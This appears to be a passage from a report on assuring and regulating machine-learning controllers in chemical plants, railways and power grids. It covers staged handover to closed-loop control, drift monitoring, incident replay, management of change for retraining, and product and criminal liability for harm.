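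| The same, if people can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full assessment is a conventional safety integrity level (SIL) assessment of the whole safety-related system. The company can also change the design until it no longer needs a full assessment.

The requirements become stricter as a company hands over control. If a wrong output could do 5 million yen of damage, a model that only informs the operator needs grade 0.1. A model whose decisions the operator merely confirms needs grade 0.2, and the company must carry out the full assessment for a model that acts alone. The ministries advise companies to plan for the stricter requirements, because the human check a system needs today may be removed later. The published Yokkaichi case describes the advisory version, so it doesn't show what grade the closed-loop version needed.

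The table also covers silent failures, which EPSF's lighter requirements for advisory systems handle badly. In another worked case, Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC use a model to sort photographs of pipes into A (needs a response), B (needs follow-up) and C (no problem). Maintenance engineers check the A and B results. If nobody checked the pipes marked C, the ministries would no longer treat the system as only informing a person, because any corrosion the model missed would also be missed in the maintenance plan. The companies also continue their usual inspection patrols.

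### The link to conventional hazard studies

The second edition explains how these grades fit with ordinary hazard studies. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), one of the most common, a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen with too much flow, too little, or some other deviation. If the team finds that the model can neither start a dangerous sequence of events nor help one spread, the company can use the table instead of doing a new SIL assessment.

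The company can also treat the worst result as less severe if there is separate protection, such as a pressure trip, and it can justify that protection's reliability. A run-time checker lowers the grade by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if engineers designed it on the basis of a SIL assessment and it runs all the time. The rule-based limits at Yokkaichi might have qualified.

Counting protection this way can be too generous. A reliable trip could move a closed-loop controller into the bottom row, where it needs grade 0 whether or not a person checks its outputs. But the simple table does not grade how often errors happen, so the company's hazard study has to cover any extra demands on the trip.

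The grade determines how much the developers must do and document. Grade 0.1 requires the first of three levels of internal quality, grade 0.2 the second and grade 1 the third. The company uses a standard template to record what it did to meet each requirement and when, or why a requirement does not apply. It adds to the record whenever it updates the model in service, and can show the record to its managers, its vendor or a regulator.

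The ministries also suggest that plant staff review the requirements and results, and that the people in charge of quality assurance be suitably independent of the developers. But the ministries place the corporate planning department, which decides whether the project goes ahead, outside the group that uses the guidelines. The completed template can show that a model met its criteria, but it may not record why someone decided that those criteria were enough for closed-loop operation.

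### Did anyone have to give permission?

The guidelines do not create a permit or change existing law, and the plant's owner has to explain its development process to regulators if they ask. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent the second edition to local authorities with a notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which it describes as advice under the Fire Organization Act. A 2020 revision to a notice under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act clarified that companies could use AI in certain legally required inspections, which is different from using it to control equipment.

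Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS Materials mentions a permit for the controller in its accounts of the trial, but they may still have needed one. Japanese law requires permission for some changes to plants that handle high-pressure gas or hazardous materials. The companies may have established that a new source of valve commands was not such a change, or obtained permission without announcing it. The public evidence suggests that the plant's owner decided to close the loop, with a subsidy and official guidelines available. No regulator is known to have approved the model itself.

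The trial also cannot count as an outside test of the guidelines, because its own leaders helped to write them. Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa, who proposed the project, and Masataka Masutani, JSR's head of production technology, both sat on the committee that worked on the guidelines. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency also lists members from ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, along with academics and researchers from public institutes. The ministries needed people who knew how plants work, and few others had tried to use such models.

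### Other routes and stopping points

ENEOS, the oil company in the same group, took a different route at its Kawasaki refinery. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021) announced that a system the two companies developed had run a butadiene extraction unit for two consecutive days. ENEOS (2023) reported that the system had been running the unit continuously since January 2023, more economically and efficiently than manual operation. According to Indian Chemical News (2024), the companies began using the system on a crude oil distillation unit in January 2024, where it monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports 930 sensors on the distillation unit and describes both units as in regular operation.

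Going from two days to continuous running was a further stage in handing over one unit. Expanding to crude oil involved new equipment and a harder task, so the butadiene results provided little evidence about whether it would work. The crude unit needed its own evidence, and the ministries likewise ask for a separate assessment of each plant that uses a model.

In the ministries' worked case, the Kawasaki system has to report whether the plant is in a state that the training covered, a safeguard that the accounts of Yokkaichi don't mention. A warning that the state is unfamiliar can show operators when to take over, which makes it more useful than a stop button alone. The system can also be wrong, and the developers set a limit on how often it may classify an unfamiliar state as familiar.

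Refineries also have to switch between types of crude oil, and companies have automated this task to different degrees. About every three days, an experienced operator spends half a day adjusting more than ten settings, and a mistake can damage equipment. In 2021 the ministries described a system from the engineering company Chiyoda that calculated the best settings with reinforcement learning and displayed them to the operator, who made the changes. ENEOS (2024) reports that its own system keeps the crude unit stable during a switch without an operator making the adjustments.

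A refinery could reasonably stop at Chiyoda's stage, because good advice can already shorten the switch and save energy, and an operator has to be at the controls anyway. A company that counts only closed-loop control as success may give up a useful human check for a small extra saving.

Operators find it harder to keep acting on a model's advice when decisions are frequent, as Google found in its data centres. In 2016 its subsidiary DeepMind reported that a trained model's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by about 40 per cent. But operators found that checking and entering the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018 the system was sending settings directly to the cooling equipment every five minutes. It worked within safety limits, the local control system checked each setting, and operators could take over. DeepMind reported that savings rose from about 12 to 30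 per cent over the first months. In later trials at two commercial sites, it reported savings of 9 and 13 per cent. The figures are hard to compare because the sites and baselines differ, but it would have been unwise to promise the commercial customers the savings reported at Google.

### Why success at one stage may not predict the next

In advisory mode, operators catch some of the model's mistakes before they do any harm. If the model makes a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators receive about 17,500 in six months. Suppose they reject 1 per cent because those settings would upset the column. The column runs well on the rest, the product meets its specification, and the trial looks like a success. In closed loop, the same model would apply about one of the bad settings every day.

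The rejected recommendations are therefore the most useful result of an advisory stage. Engineers should find out why operators rejected each one and whether the automatic limits would have blocked it. The public accounts of Yokkaichi don't include the number of rejections or the reasons for them.

Passing several stages is strong evidence only if the stages test for different faults. Suppose a bad controller has a one-in-five chance of passing each of three stages. If the results are independent, only 1 bad controller in 125 will pass all three. But a controller that fails only when the cooling water stops will pass every stage if the water never stops. Before each stage, the company should identify the faults that stage could expose and earlier ones could not. A short closed-loop run can expose instability, and a full year can expose problems that appear only in certain seasons.

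The evidence also applies only to the model and limits it was gathered under. At Yokkaichi, the current model keeps the liquid within about 5 per cent of the target level. Staff would like to reduce this to about 2 per cent and have been building a new model. They say they can switch straight back to the current one if the new one doesn't work, which is a good fallback. But the new model may move the valves differently, so it should go through the early stages itself, without credit for the current model's record.

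Returning to manual control can also become harder over time. When the Yokkaichi trial began, operators could take over easily because they had been adjusting the valves by hand all day. After four years of automatic control, some of their colleagues may never have adjusted them by hand. In METI's casebook, Kansai Electric Power describes a similar worry about automation at its power stations, and it has added experienced workers' practical knowledge to its manuals. Manuals help, but a company that relies on manual control as a fallback should also have operators practise it regularly.

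### The pressure to move on

An advisory stage costs money and saves little work, since operators still have to make every change. One aim at Yokkaichi was to reduce their workload, which required closing the loop. Yokogawa also had a commercial interest, since it had launched a paid autonomous-control service on 27 February 2023, a month before the companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller.

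None of this shows that they moved too fast. Six months is a long time to delay the savings, and the plant kept its conventional protection. But the people closest to the evidence had reasons to want a good result. Plant staff received a company award for the project. They told Yokogawa they had "no worries at all" about letting AI control the plant. Although no trial could establish that a controller is 100 per cent reliable, one of them gave it that rating.

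In METI's casebook, Yokogawa and JSR advise other companies to explain the benefits of new technology to the staff who will use it and to address their concerns one by one. This is sensible when a concern comes from a misunderstanding. But an operator who distrusts a valve movement may have noticed a real fault, and a project team trying to win support can easily treat the objection as a morale problem.

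A company can resist this pressure by setting the conditions for each stage before it begins and letting someone outside the project decide whether to advance the controller or send it back. At Yokkaichi, the procedure was to return the model to training if engineers could not explain its behaviour. That was easy while the model was still in the simulator. It would have been much harder after the companies had announced a world first, so the people who made the announcement should not decide whether to go back.

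## Keeping an acceptance valid when things change

Once a learned controller has passed its final trial, the company has evidence about one version of the model in one scope of use. That evidence can stop being valid if engineers retrain the model, the equipment around it changes, or real-world conditions no longer match the training data.

| What changes | On a train that reads signals by camera | On the distillation column | Who could know beforehand |
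|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Engineers retrain it on new pictures | Engineers retrain it for a new feed | The company that runs it |
| The equipment around it | The camera ages, or a fitter installs a tinted windscreen | A technician fits a slower transmitter | Maintenance staff for a replacement, nobody for slow ageing |
| The world | The track manager puts up a new type of signal gantry | The composition of the feed shifts | The track manager or the supplier |

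The ageing sensor, the windscreen and the gantry are EPSF's examples. The gantry is the most awkward, because the company that installs it may not run the trains. Human drivers would cope easily with a gantry of a slightly different shape, so the track manager might judge that the change is not significant. In Britain, ORR requires companies to agree on how to manage a shared risk when a change is significant. For a lesser change, the track manager must record its decision and still meet general duties to assess risk, but it could easily overlook the effect on a camera on another company's train.

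### Noticing that accuracy has fallen

EPSF's second requirement, R2, is a monitoring process that ensures the model keeps the accuracy its owner demonstrated for authorisation. EPSF leaves open how to do this and whether the model's certification needs a periodic review like the one for remedial action schemes on the American grid.

A signal reader is fairly easy to monitor if the signalling centre records what each signal displayed. Suppose 20 trains together pass 10,000 signals a day, and the model misreads one. Then a new gantry goes up, which each train passes once a day and the model misreads half the time. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.99 to 99.89 per cent, which staff might not notice. Counting errors by location would show ten at the new gantry on the first day.

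By then, trains have already misread a signal ten times. It would be safer for the track manager to announce the gantry in advance, so that the train operator can test the model on pictures of it or keep a driver in charge on that line.

An obstacle detector is harder to monitor, because nobody keeps a list of the obstacles it missed. The railway can still monitor the model's input. If the camera photographed the same test card in the depot every night, engineers could see the camera losing contrast before the detector missed an obstacle.

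Accuracy can also fall when every individual input looks normal. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, says that a trained model tends to do better on inputs that were common in its training data. Its measured accuracy therefore depends on how often each kind of input occurs. For example, a detector might miss 0.1 per cent of obstacles in daylight and 5 per cent at dusk. If 3 per cent of obstacles appear at dusk, it misses about 0.25 per cent overall. If a new timetable raises that share to 20 per cent, it misses 1.08 per cent, even though the model, the camera and the obstacles are the same. That is over the 1 per cent target that the safe.trAIn project set.

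### Replaying an incident

EPSF's third requirement, R3, is that investigators can reproduce what the system did in an accident or incident. French rail companies report more than 20,000 safety events to EPSF each year. The company, EPSF or the national accident investigation bureau looks for the causes, depending on how serious the event is. Replaying the event lets investigators find out whether the model gave a wrong output or something else failed.

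They need the system in the state it was in at the time, and the inputs it received. EPSF concludes that, for now, the model must be frozen, meaning it stops learning before it enters service. A robust "black box" must also record the input data over a long enough period.

If a train with an obstacle detector hits a fallen tree, the investigators would need to recover:

- the model's exact parameters, the code that prepares images for it, and the type of computer it ran on
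- the images before the collision, including earlier ones that the model was comparing them with, and the time each arrived
- anything else the model carried over from earlier images
- the model's outputs, the fixed rules that acted on them, the train's speed and braking, and anything a driver did.

The images take up most of the space. A camera that takes 20 uncompressed colour pictures a second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, produces about 450 gigabytes an hour. If the preparation code shrinks each picture to a ninth of its size, recording the smaller pictures takes 50 gigabytes an hour, but then investigators can't tell whether the preparation code removed the tree. EPSF expects the company to justify the point at which it records. The column needs far less storage, since thirty readings every 15 minutes fill less than 10 megabytes a year.

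The recorder needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the model, such as an impact sensor, and enough memory to keep the minutes before the trigger. If a railway saved space by keeping full images only when the train brakes hard, it would lose the most important cases, in which the model detected nothing and the train did not brake.

In answer to a question raised in EPSF, freezing a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for replay. If a model on the column learned every night, the company could still replay it by saving each night's parameters, which would take about 7 megabytes a year for 5,000 parameters. Investigators can't replay even a frozen model if they have lost the inputs. The stronger reason to freeze a model is that its accuracy figures apply only to the version engineers tested.

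Investigators must also be able to explain a wrong output. On the column, they could rerun the event thirty times, each time replacing one sensor reading with a normal value. If the valve command changes only when one thermometer's reading is replaced, they have found the reading that mattered, but not why training made the model so sensitive to it. Adelard is sceptical of tools that explain outputs to operators and judges that current ones do not give correct and understandable explanations.

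EPSF describes a quick analysis after an accident to decide whether the model might be involved and pose a serious, imminent risk. If so, the railway would have to suspend every identical system. A full explanation can take weeks, so the railway may have to suspend a whole fleet before it knows whether the model contributed to the accident.

### Is a retrained model a replacement in kind?

Process plants use management of change, a written procedure for reviewing a change before making it. In the United States, for example, the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to have such a procedure. It must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. The employer decides whether to make the change and must audit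 its own compliance at least every three years.

The procedure doesn't apply to a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn pump for an identical one qualifies. A company might argue that a retrained model also qualifies, since it runs on the same computer, reads the same sensors and meets the same written specification.

A retrained model would not be a replacement in kind, even if it meets the same specification, because the specification leaves most of a trained model's behaviour open. Two models can both hold the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level and still move the valves very differently when the cooling water stops. OSHA's guidance also lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. In Europe, a text on management of change from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre counts even a new value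 for a process variable as a change that can affect risk. Reinstalling the identical model file on an identical computer would be a replacement in kind.

OSHA suggests that one authorised person could review a minor, well-understood change using a checklist. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. A company should treat retraining as a complex change, because nobody can tell from the new parameters how the controller's behaviour has changed. The three departments may not have anyone who understands machine learning, so the company should add a reviewer who does and who didn't train the model.

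On a British railway, the company that proposes retraining a controller decides whether the change is significant. Under the European method on which British law is based, the company must consider whether it could reverse the change, which is easier if it keeps the old model. It must also take into account recent changes that it judged not significant, so a company that retrains every month can't assess each update in isolation.

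### One retraining, step by step

In a hypothetical case, the column's owner switches to a feed with more of the heavier component. Operators used to take over from the controller about once every six months, but have now done so four times in six weeks.

1. A process engineer proposes retraining and fills in the change form. Until it is finished, the conventional controller runs the column, because the old evidence does not cover the new feed.
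2. Engineers store everything that shaped the old model. Adelard lists the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. Even the order of the training data can matter.
3. They collect data on the new feed, set part of it aside for testing, and train on the rest together with the old data.
4. They repeat all the tests, including those for the old feed. In 1,000 simulated upsets, the run-time checker had to correct the old model 12 times. It corrects the new model only 5 times, but in 3 of those upsets the old model had needed no help.
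5. The hazard team studies those 3 upsets and decides whether they could increase demands on the pressure trip. If so, the model goes back to training.
6. The new model runs in shadow mode, and then on day shifts within narrow limits. OSHA also applies management of change to temporary changes, which have led to catastrophes. The form therefore gives this trial an end date.
7. Operations, maintenance, safety and the machine-learning reviewer sign. Engineers update the operating instructions, and operators learn what will be different before the model takes over.
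8. The model returns to full service, with the old one in storage. If the feed changes back, the company can reinstall the old model without new training.

The fourth step explains why Adelard expects any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation. With conventional software, engineers can usually show that a repair has not introduced faults elsewhere, but retraining can remove one error and add another that seems unrelated. A revised model, like the one Yokkaichi put into service in April 2022, carries the same risk.

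### Approving future changes in advance

American makers of medical devices can get permission for some retraining before they do it. As FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains, a maker can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews both. The current edition, which FDA issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

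- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The protocol specifies what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift, and what results the new version must achieve. If the new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the version. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling a device that departs from the plan can lead to seizure or an injunction.

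One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor that gives too many false alarms. The plan lets the maker retrain it to reduce them, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original device. FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version. If each update were compared only with the version before and could lose one percentage point, a monitor that first detected 95 per cent of emergencies could fall to 85 per cent after ten acceptable updates.

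*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a device that helps to diagnose a lung disease, was retrained under such a plan. The updated version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, on patients whose data was not used in training, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers saw this as a missed opportunity but could not identify what was holding makers back. One limit is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) points out. A railway could plan for more pictures of known gantries, but not for a gantry design that does not exist yet.

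An infrastructure regulator could use the plan only where there is an approval to attach it to. Where a chemical works or grid company can already retrain a controller on its own authority, a plan would add a requirement without saving time. It could save time on a railway or for a remedial action scheme, where an outside body gives approval.

The regulator would also need acceptance criteria for each hazard. Someone other than the developer, perhaps the independent assessor, should hold test images that the developer never sees, so that repeated retraining doesn't fit the model to the test. The regulator would have to know which version each train is running, and be able to stop an update or order a return to the old version. Testing is harder for a single plant, because the only data may come from one column's history and a simulator, whereas a device maker can test on records from many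 hospitals.

Approving a plan for changes in advance doesn't eliminate review work, either. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators expects the first review to become more complex and expects that revisions to the plan will usually need a new authorisation.

The EU's AI Act already has a similar provision. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a change doesn't require a new conformity assessment if the provider defined it during the first one. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Providers in electricity supply generally assess themselves, so they could be approving their own plans for changes.

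### Frozen models and continual learning

The case for continual learning is that a frozen model gets worse as the world changes, and the deterioration may go unreported. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Rail incident reports could have the same gap. If a detector goes from missing 1 per cent of obstacles to missing 2 per cent, there is no incident to report until a train meets an obstacle the detector has missed.

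A model that learns in service could adapt to an ageing sensor or a new feed within days. But it could also learn from a faulty sensor's readings, and no one would have tested the version in control. Continual learning also doesn't fit management of change, because a model that alters itself every night would need a new change form each time. Adelard considers continual learning infeasible to justify in most cases and would limit it to uses where the system can tolerate anything the model might do.

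Even occasional retraining limits the evidence from operation. A controller that gets new parameters every six months never runs for more than about 4,400 hours as one version. Under the zero-failure rule, that many hours can support a claimed dangerous failure rate no lower than about 1 in 1,500 per hour. Freezing the parameters for ten years would allow a stronger claim, but only if the plant also stayed the same. A company whose safety argument rests on a separate pressure trip depends less on these hours and can retrain more often.

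For most controllers, the sensible arrangement is a frozen model that engineers replace on a schedule. Whether this works depends on how fast the model deteriorates and how long a replacement takes. If a detector enters service with a miss rate of *m*, the limit is *L* and the rate rises by *d* a month, it stays within the limit for

(*L* − *m*) / *d* months

If the detector's rate starts at 0.5 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, it reaches the 1 per cent limit after five months. If retraining and revalidation take three months, engineers have to start by the end of the second month. If they take eight, the replacement arrives three months late even if work starts immediately, and the railway has to narrow the scope of use or put drivers back in charge. A plan approved in advance could shorten the wait.

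Engineers can also make the model last longer. Adelard points out that more varied training data may reduce a model's accuracy somewhat but make it more resilient to change. If the detector started at 0.6 per cent and worsened by only 0.04 points a month, it would last ten months, long enough to complete the eight-month replacement.

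## Who answers for harm

When a company retrains a controller and the new version hurts someone, the signed change form becomes evidence. People often use "liability" to mean any of three possible consequences. A regulator can penalise the company for breaking a rule, the injured person can claim compensation, and a prosecutor can bring criminal charges.

These consequences can differ greatly in size, as they did after a fire in California in November 2018. The fire started when a worn hook on an old transmission tower broke, and it killed 85 people. No learned controller was involved. The state's utility regulator penalised the tower's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, about $1.9 billion for this and earlier fires, mostly by refusing to let it recover costs from customers. The company went bankrupt and agreed to put $13.5 billion into a trust for fire victims, half of it in its own shares.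 The trust has paid victims roughly 70 per cent of what it determined they were owed. Prosecutors charged no individuals, but the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million.

| Who | Regulator's penalty | Compensation | Criminal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | The usual target | For carelessness, and as a manufacturer if it built or substantially changed the controller | For breaking safety law or, in the worst cases, manslaughter |
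| Supplier | Under product-safety law | For a defective product or a broken contract | For supplying unsafe equipment |
| Independent assessor | May lose its recognition | For careless assessment, if national law allows the claim | Rare |
| Individual operator or engineer | May lose a professional certificate | Usually the employer pays | For serious carelessness |

### The duty stays with the operating company

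HSE applies British safety law whatever technology a company uses, so a chemical works cannot defend itself by blaming the model. HSE has no general power to fine companies, so it takes them to court. Breaching the Health and Safety at Work Act is a crime, so a company that is penalised also receives a criminal conviction. Once prosecutors have shown that the company exposed people to a risk, the company has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. HSE can also act against suppliers, because it regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery.

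The EU's railway safety directive makes train operators and track managers responsible for safe operation, each for its own part of the system. They must also control risks from suppliers and contractors. A train operator keeps this duty after the authority has authorised a train with a trained model on board.

On the North American grid, NERC and its regional bodies penalise the registered company, and the law allows penalties of more than $1.5 million per breach per day. In February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled protective equipment while looking for a fault in a switch. A short circuit followed, and large parts of southern Florida lost power. Although one employee had made the mistake, the company agreed to a $25 million settlement, which FERC approved.

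A similar mistake by a learned controller would not necessarily lead to a penalty, because NERC penalises breaches of its standards and the controller's owner could have complied with all of them.

### The person at the console

Individuals are most exposed to criminal law, and someone who supervises an automatic system can be more exposed than the company that built it. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

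The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. A control-room operator who approves 720 valve movements in a shift could easily become one. If one of those movements caused an accident, the log would record the operator's approval, but not that a proper check would have taken longer than the time available.

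British law requires employees to take reasonable care, but directors and managers also commit an offence if the company broke the law with their consent or through their neglect. A manager who knew that operators had no time to check the model's advice, and still counted their approval as a safeguard, would be harder to defend in court than the operator.

### Why a blackout seldom leads to compensation

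A controller that blacked out a city could cause enormous losses, and the grid company might pay for very little of that. American utilities sell electricity under tariffs, which set prices and conditions and need a state regulator's approval. Many tariffs exclude compensation for outages caused by ordinary negligence.

When New York lost power on 13 July 1977, Con Edison's tariff excluded liability for ordinary negligence, so customers had to prove gross negligence, a far more serious lack of care. A grocery company, Food Pageant, proved it, and the state's highest court upheld its award in 1981. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on dark stairs while going to the basement for water because the blackout had cut off his supply. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), the same court ruled that Con Edison owed him nothing for the injury, even if it had been grossly negligent. The landlord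 was the customer for the electricity that lit the stairs, and the judges wanted to keep the company's liability manageable.

Such limits on liability are defensible because a utility must serve everyone at a regulated price. If it had to pay for all the spoiled food and lost trade, its customers would eventually cover the payments through their bills. But the limits also mean that a grid company choosing between two controllers bears little of the cost of picking the one that fails more often.

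A European company can't use a tariff this way against a claim for a defective product. EU law counts electricity as a product, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable for damage an overvoltage caused to household appliances. A learned voltage controller that let voltages rise too far could cause the same damage. Claiming for an outage under these rules is harder, because the customer's complaint is that no electricity arrived. The rules don't cover a shop's lost sales at all.

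### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data without proving that anyone was careless. They must still prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused the harm.

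Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the plant's own computer or on a vendor's servers. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that develops a controller for its own use. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a model learned its dangerous behaviour after delivery if it designed the model to be able to learn such behaviour.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as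 far as they can.

The new rules apply to products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. A controller installed in 2022 therefore stays under the 1985 law unless it is substantially modified. A substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the change, even if the change was a software update or came from the model's continuous learning.

Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk. A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control legally becomes the manufacturer.

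This gives vendors and plant owners opposite interests in how they describe retraining. If the vendor's risk assessment covers retraining for new feeds, as an American medical-device maker's change plan would, then retraining within that plan is less likely to count as substantial, and the vendor remains the manufacturer. If the assessment doesn't cover retraining, an owner that retrains the model may take over the vendor's liability without realising it. The owner should settle who bears that liability in the purchase contract, although no contract can take away the injured person's claim.

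The directive covers defective products, but a claim that a company used a sound product carelessly still depends on national law. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission concluded that governments were unlikely to agree. It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). EU law therefore helps an injured person prove a case against the company that made a controller, but not against one that only ran it.

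### What the AI Act counts as critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act imposes duties and fines but creates no right to compensation. Its high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not cover chemical plants or railways. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for AI in trains to rail law.

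In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for the critical-infrastructure category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the obligations because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

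Systems already in service on those dates are exempt from the obligations unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that lawfully sold even one unit beforehand can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change, and until someone decides, a vendor has a reason not to retrain an ageing model.

The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to optimise aspects of performance unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

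That leaves it unclear how to treat a grid controller whose only stated purpose is to reduce energy losses, because it could still push voltages to a dangerous level. The test in TR 5469 is whether a controller changes how often the protection has to act, which would work better here than relying on the vendor's stated purpose.

The Commission's draft guidelines are narrower still. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system would be high-risk in this category only if the company using it is a designated "critical entity" under another EU law, so the same controller could fall inside the category on one network and outside it on a similar one.

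Some of the practical cases in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. Another system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not high-risk, because it "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A system that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect stability.

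The page also excludes a system that warns the control centre of coming outages, partly because a false warning causes no outage. That reasoning does not cover a failure to warn. The Commission relies on the company having other safeguards, which an inspector would need to check before accepting the exclusion.

### A retrained controller and an injured contractor

Suppose a chemical plant buys a learned controller for its distillation column in January 2027. The plant is in an EU country that has adopted the new liability rules. In June, the plant's engineers use a tool from the vendor to retrain the model for a heavier feed. In simulation, the run-time checker has to correct the retrained model in three upsets that the old model handled unaided. The hazard team decides that these upsets are too unlikely to matter and signs the change form.

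In September the flow of cooling water drops. The controller adds steam, the pressure reaches 8 bar, and the trip shuts the steam valve. The sudden closure sends a pressure surge back along the steam pipe, a gasket fails, and steam burns a contractor repairing insulation nearby. The trip worked and may have prevented a rupture, but emergency stops carry their own risks.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Likely defence |
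|---|---|---|
| Contractor against the owner, for carelessness | The owner ignored the three simulated upsets, or let people work beside the pipe without protection | It followed its change procedure, and the trip worked |
| Contractor against the owner, as manufacturer | Retraining was a substantial modification and made the controller defective | The vendor had foreseen retraining, or still controlled it |
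| Contractor against the vendor | The controller or the retraining tool was defective | The defect arose after delivery, outside the vendor's control |
| Owner against the vendor, for lost production | The vendor broke the contract | The contract limits damages |
| Prosecutor against the owner | The owner broke safety law | It had done everything reasonably practicable |

Causation is the hardest thing to prove, because plants also trip with good controllers. If the plant trips *r*₀ times a year with the old model and *r*₁ times with the new one, and nothing else has changed, the probability that retraining caused a given trip is

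(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

The probability is 90 per cent if the rate rose from 0.1 to 1 trip a year, but only a third if it rose from 0.1 to 0.15. In the second case the contractor would lose in an English court, which asks whether a cause is more likely than not. Many other European courts require a higher probability. After a single trip, nobody knows *r*₁ well enough to choose between these figures.

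If the owner has kept both models and the sensor readings, a replay is more useful. Engineers can run each model in a simulator from the column's state just before the cooling failed. If the old model cuts the steam in time and the new one does not, the contractor has strong evidence. The owner could object that the old model might never have brought the column to that state, so the engineers should also run the test from earlier starting points.

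The contractor would have no access to the models or the simulator without a court's help. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and the court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The order covers only evidence the defendant still has, so it helps less if the owner has already deleted the old model.

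The directive also helps the contractor if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The contractor then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the injury, without having to explain how the model works. The defendant can still rebut the presumption. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this help easier to get, which may conflict with the directive, since countries are supposed to apply the same rules.

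The vendor's defence depends on who controlled the retraining. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after delivery, but not if the defect came from software or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes authorising or consenting to a change. A vendor whose staff checked the retrained model before it went live would struggle to use this defence. A vendor that only sold the tool has a better argument, although the directive also treats the ability to send updates as a form of control.

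An owner that counts as a manufacturer could try to show that the defect lay in a part of the product it had not modified. That defence suits a pump with a new motor and an old casing, but it is hard to apply to a neural network because retraining can change all of the network's parameters at once.

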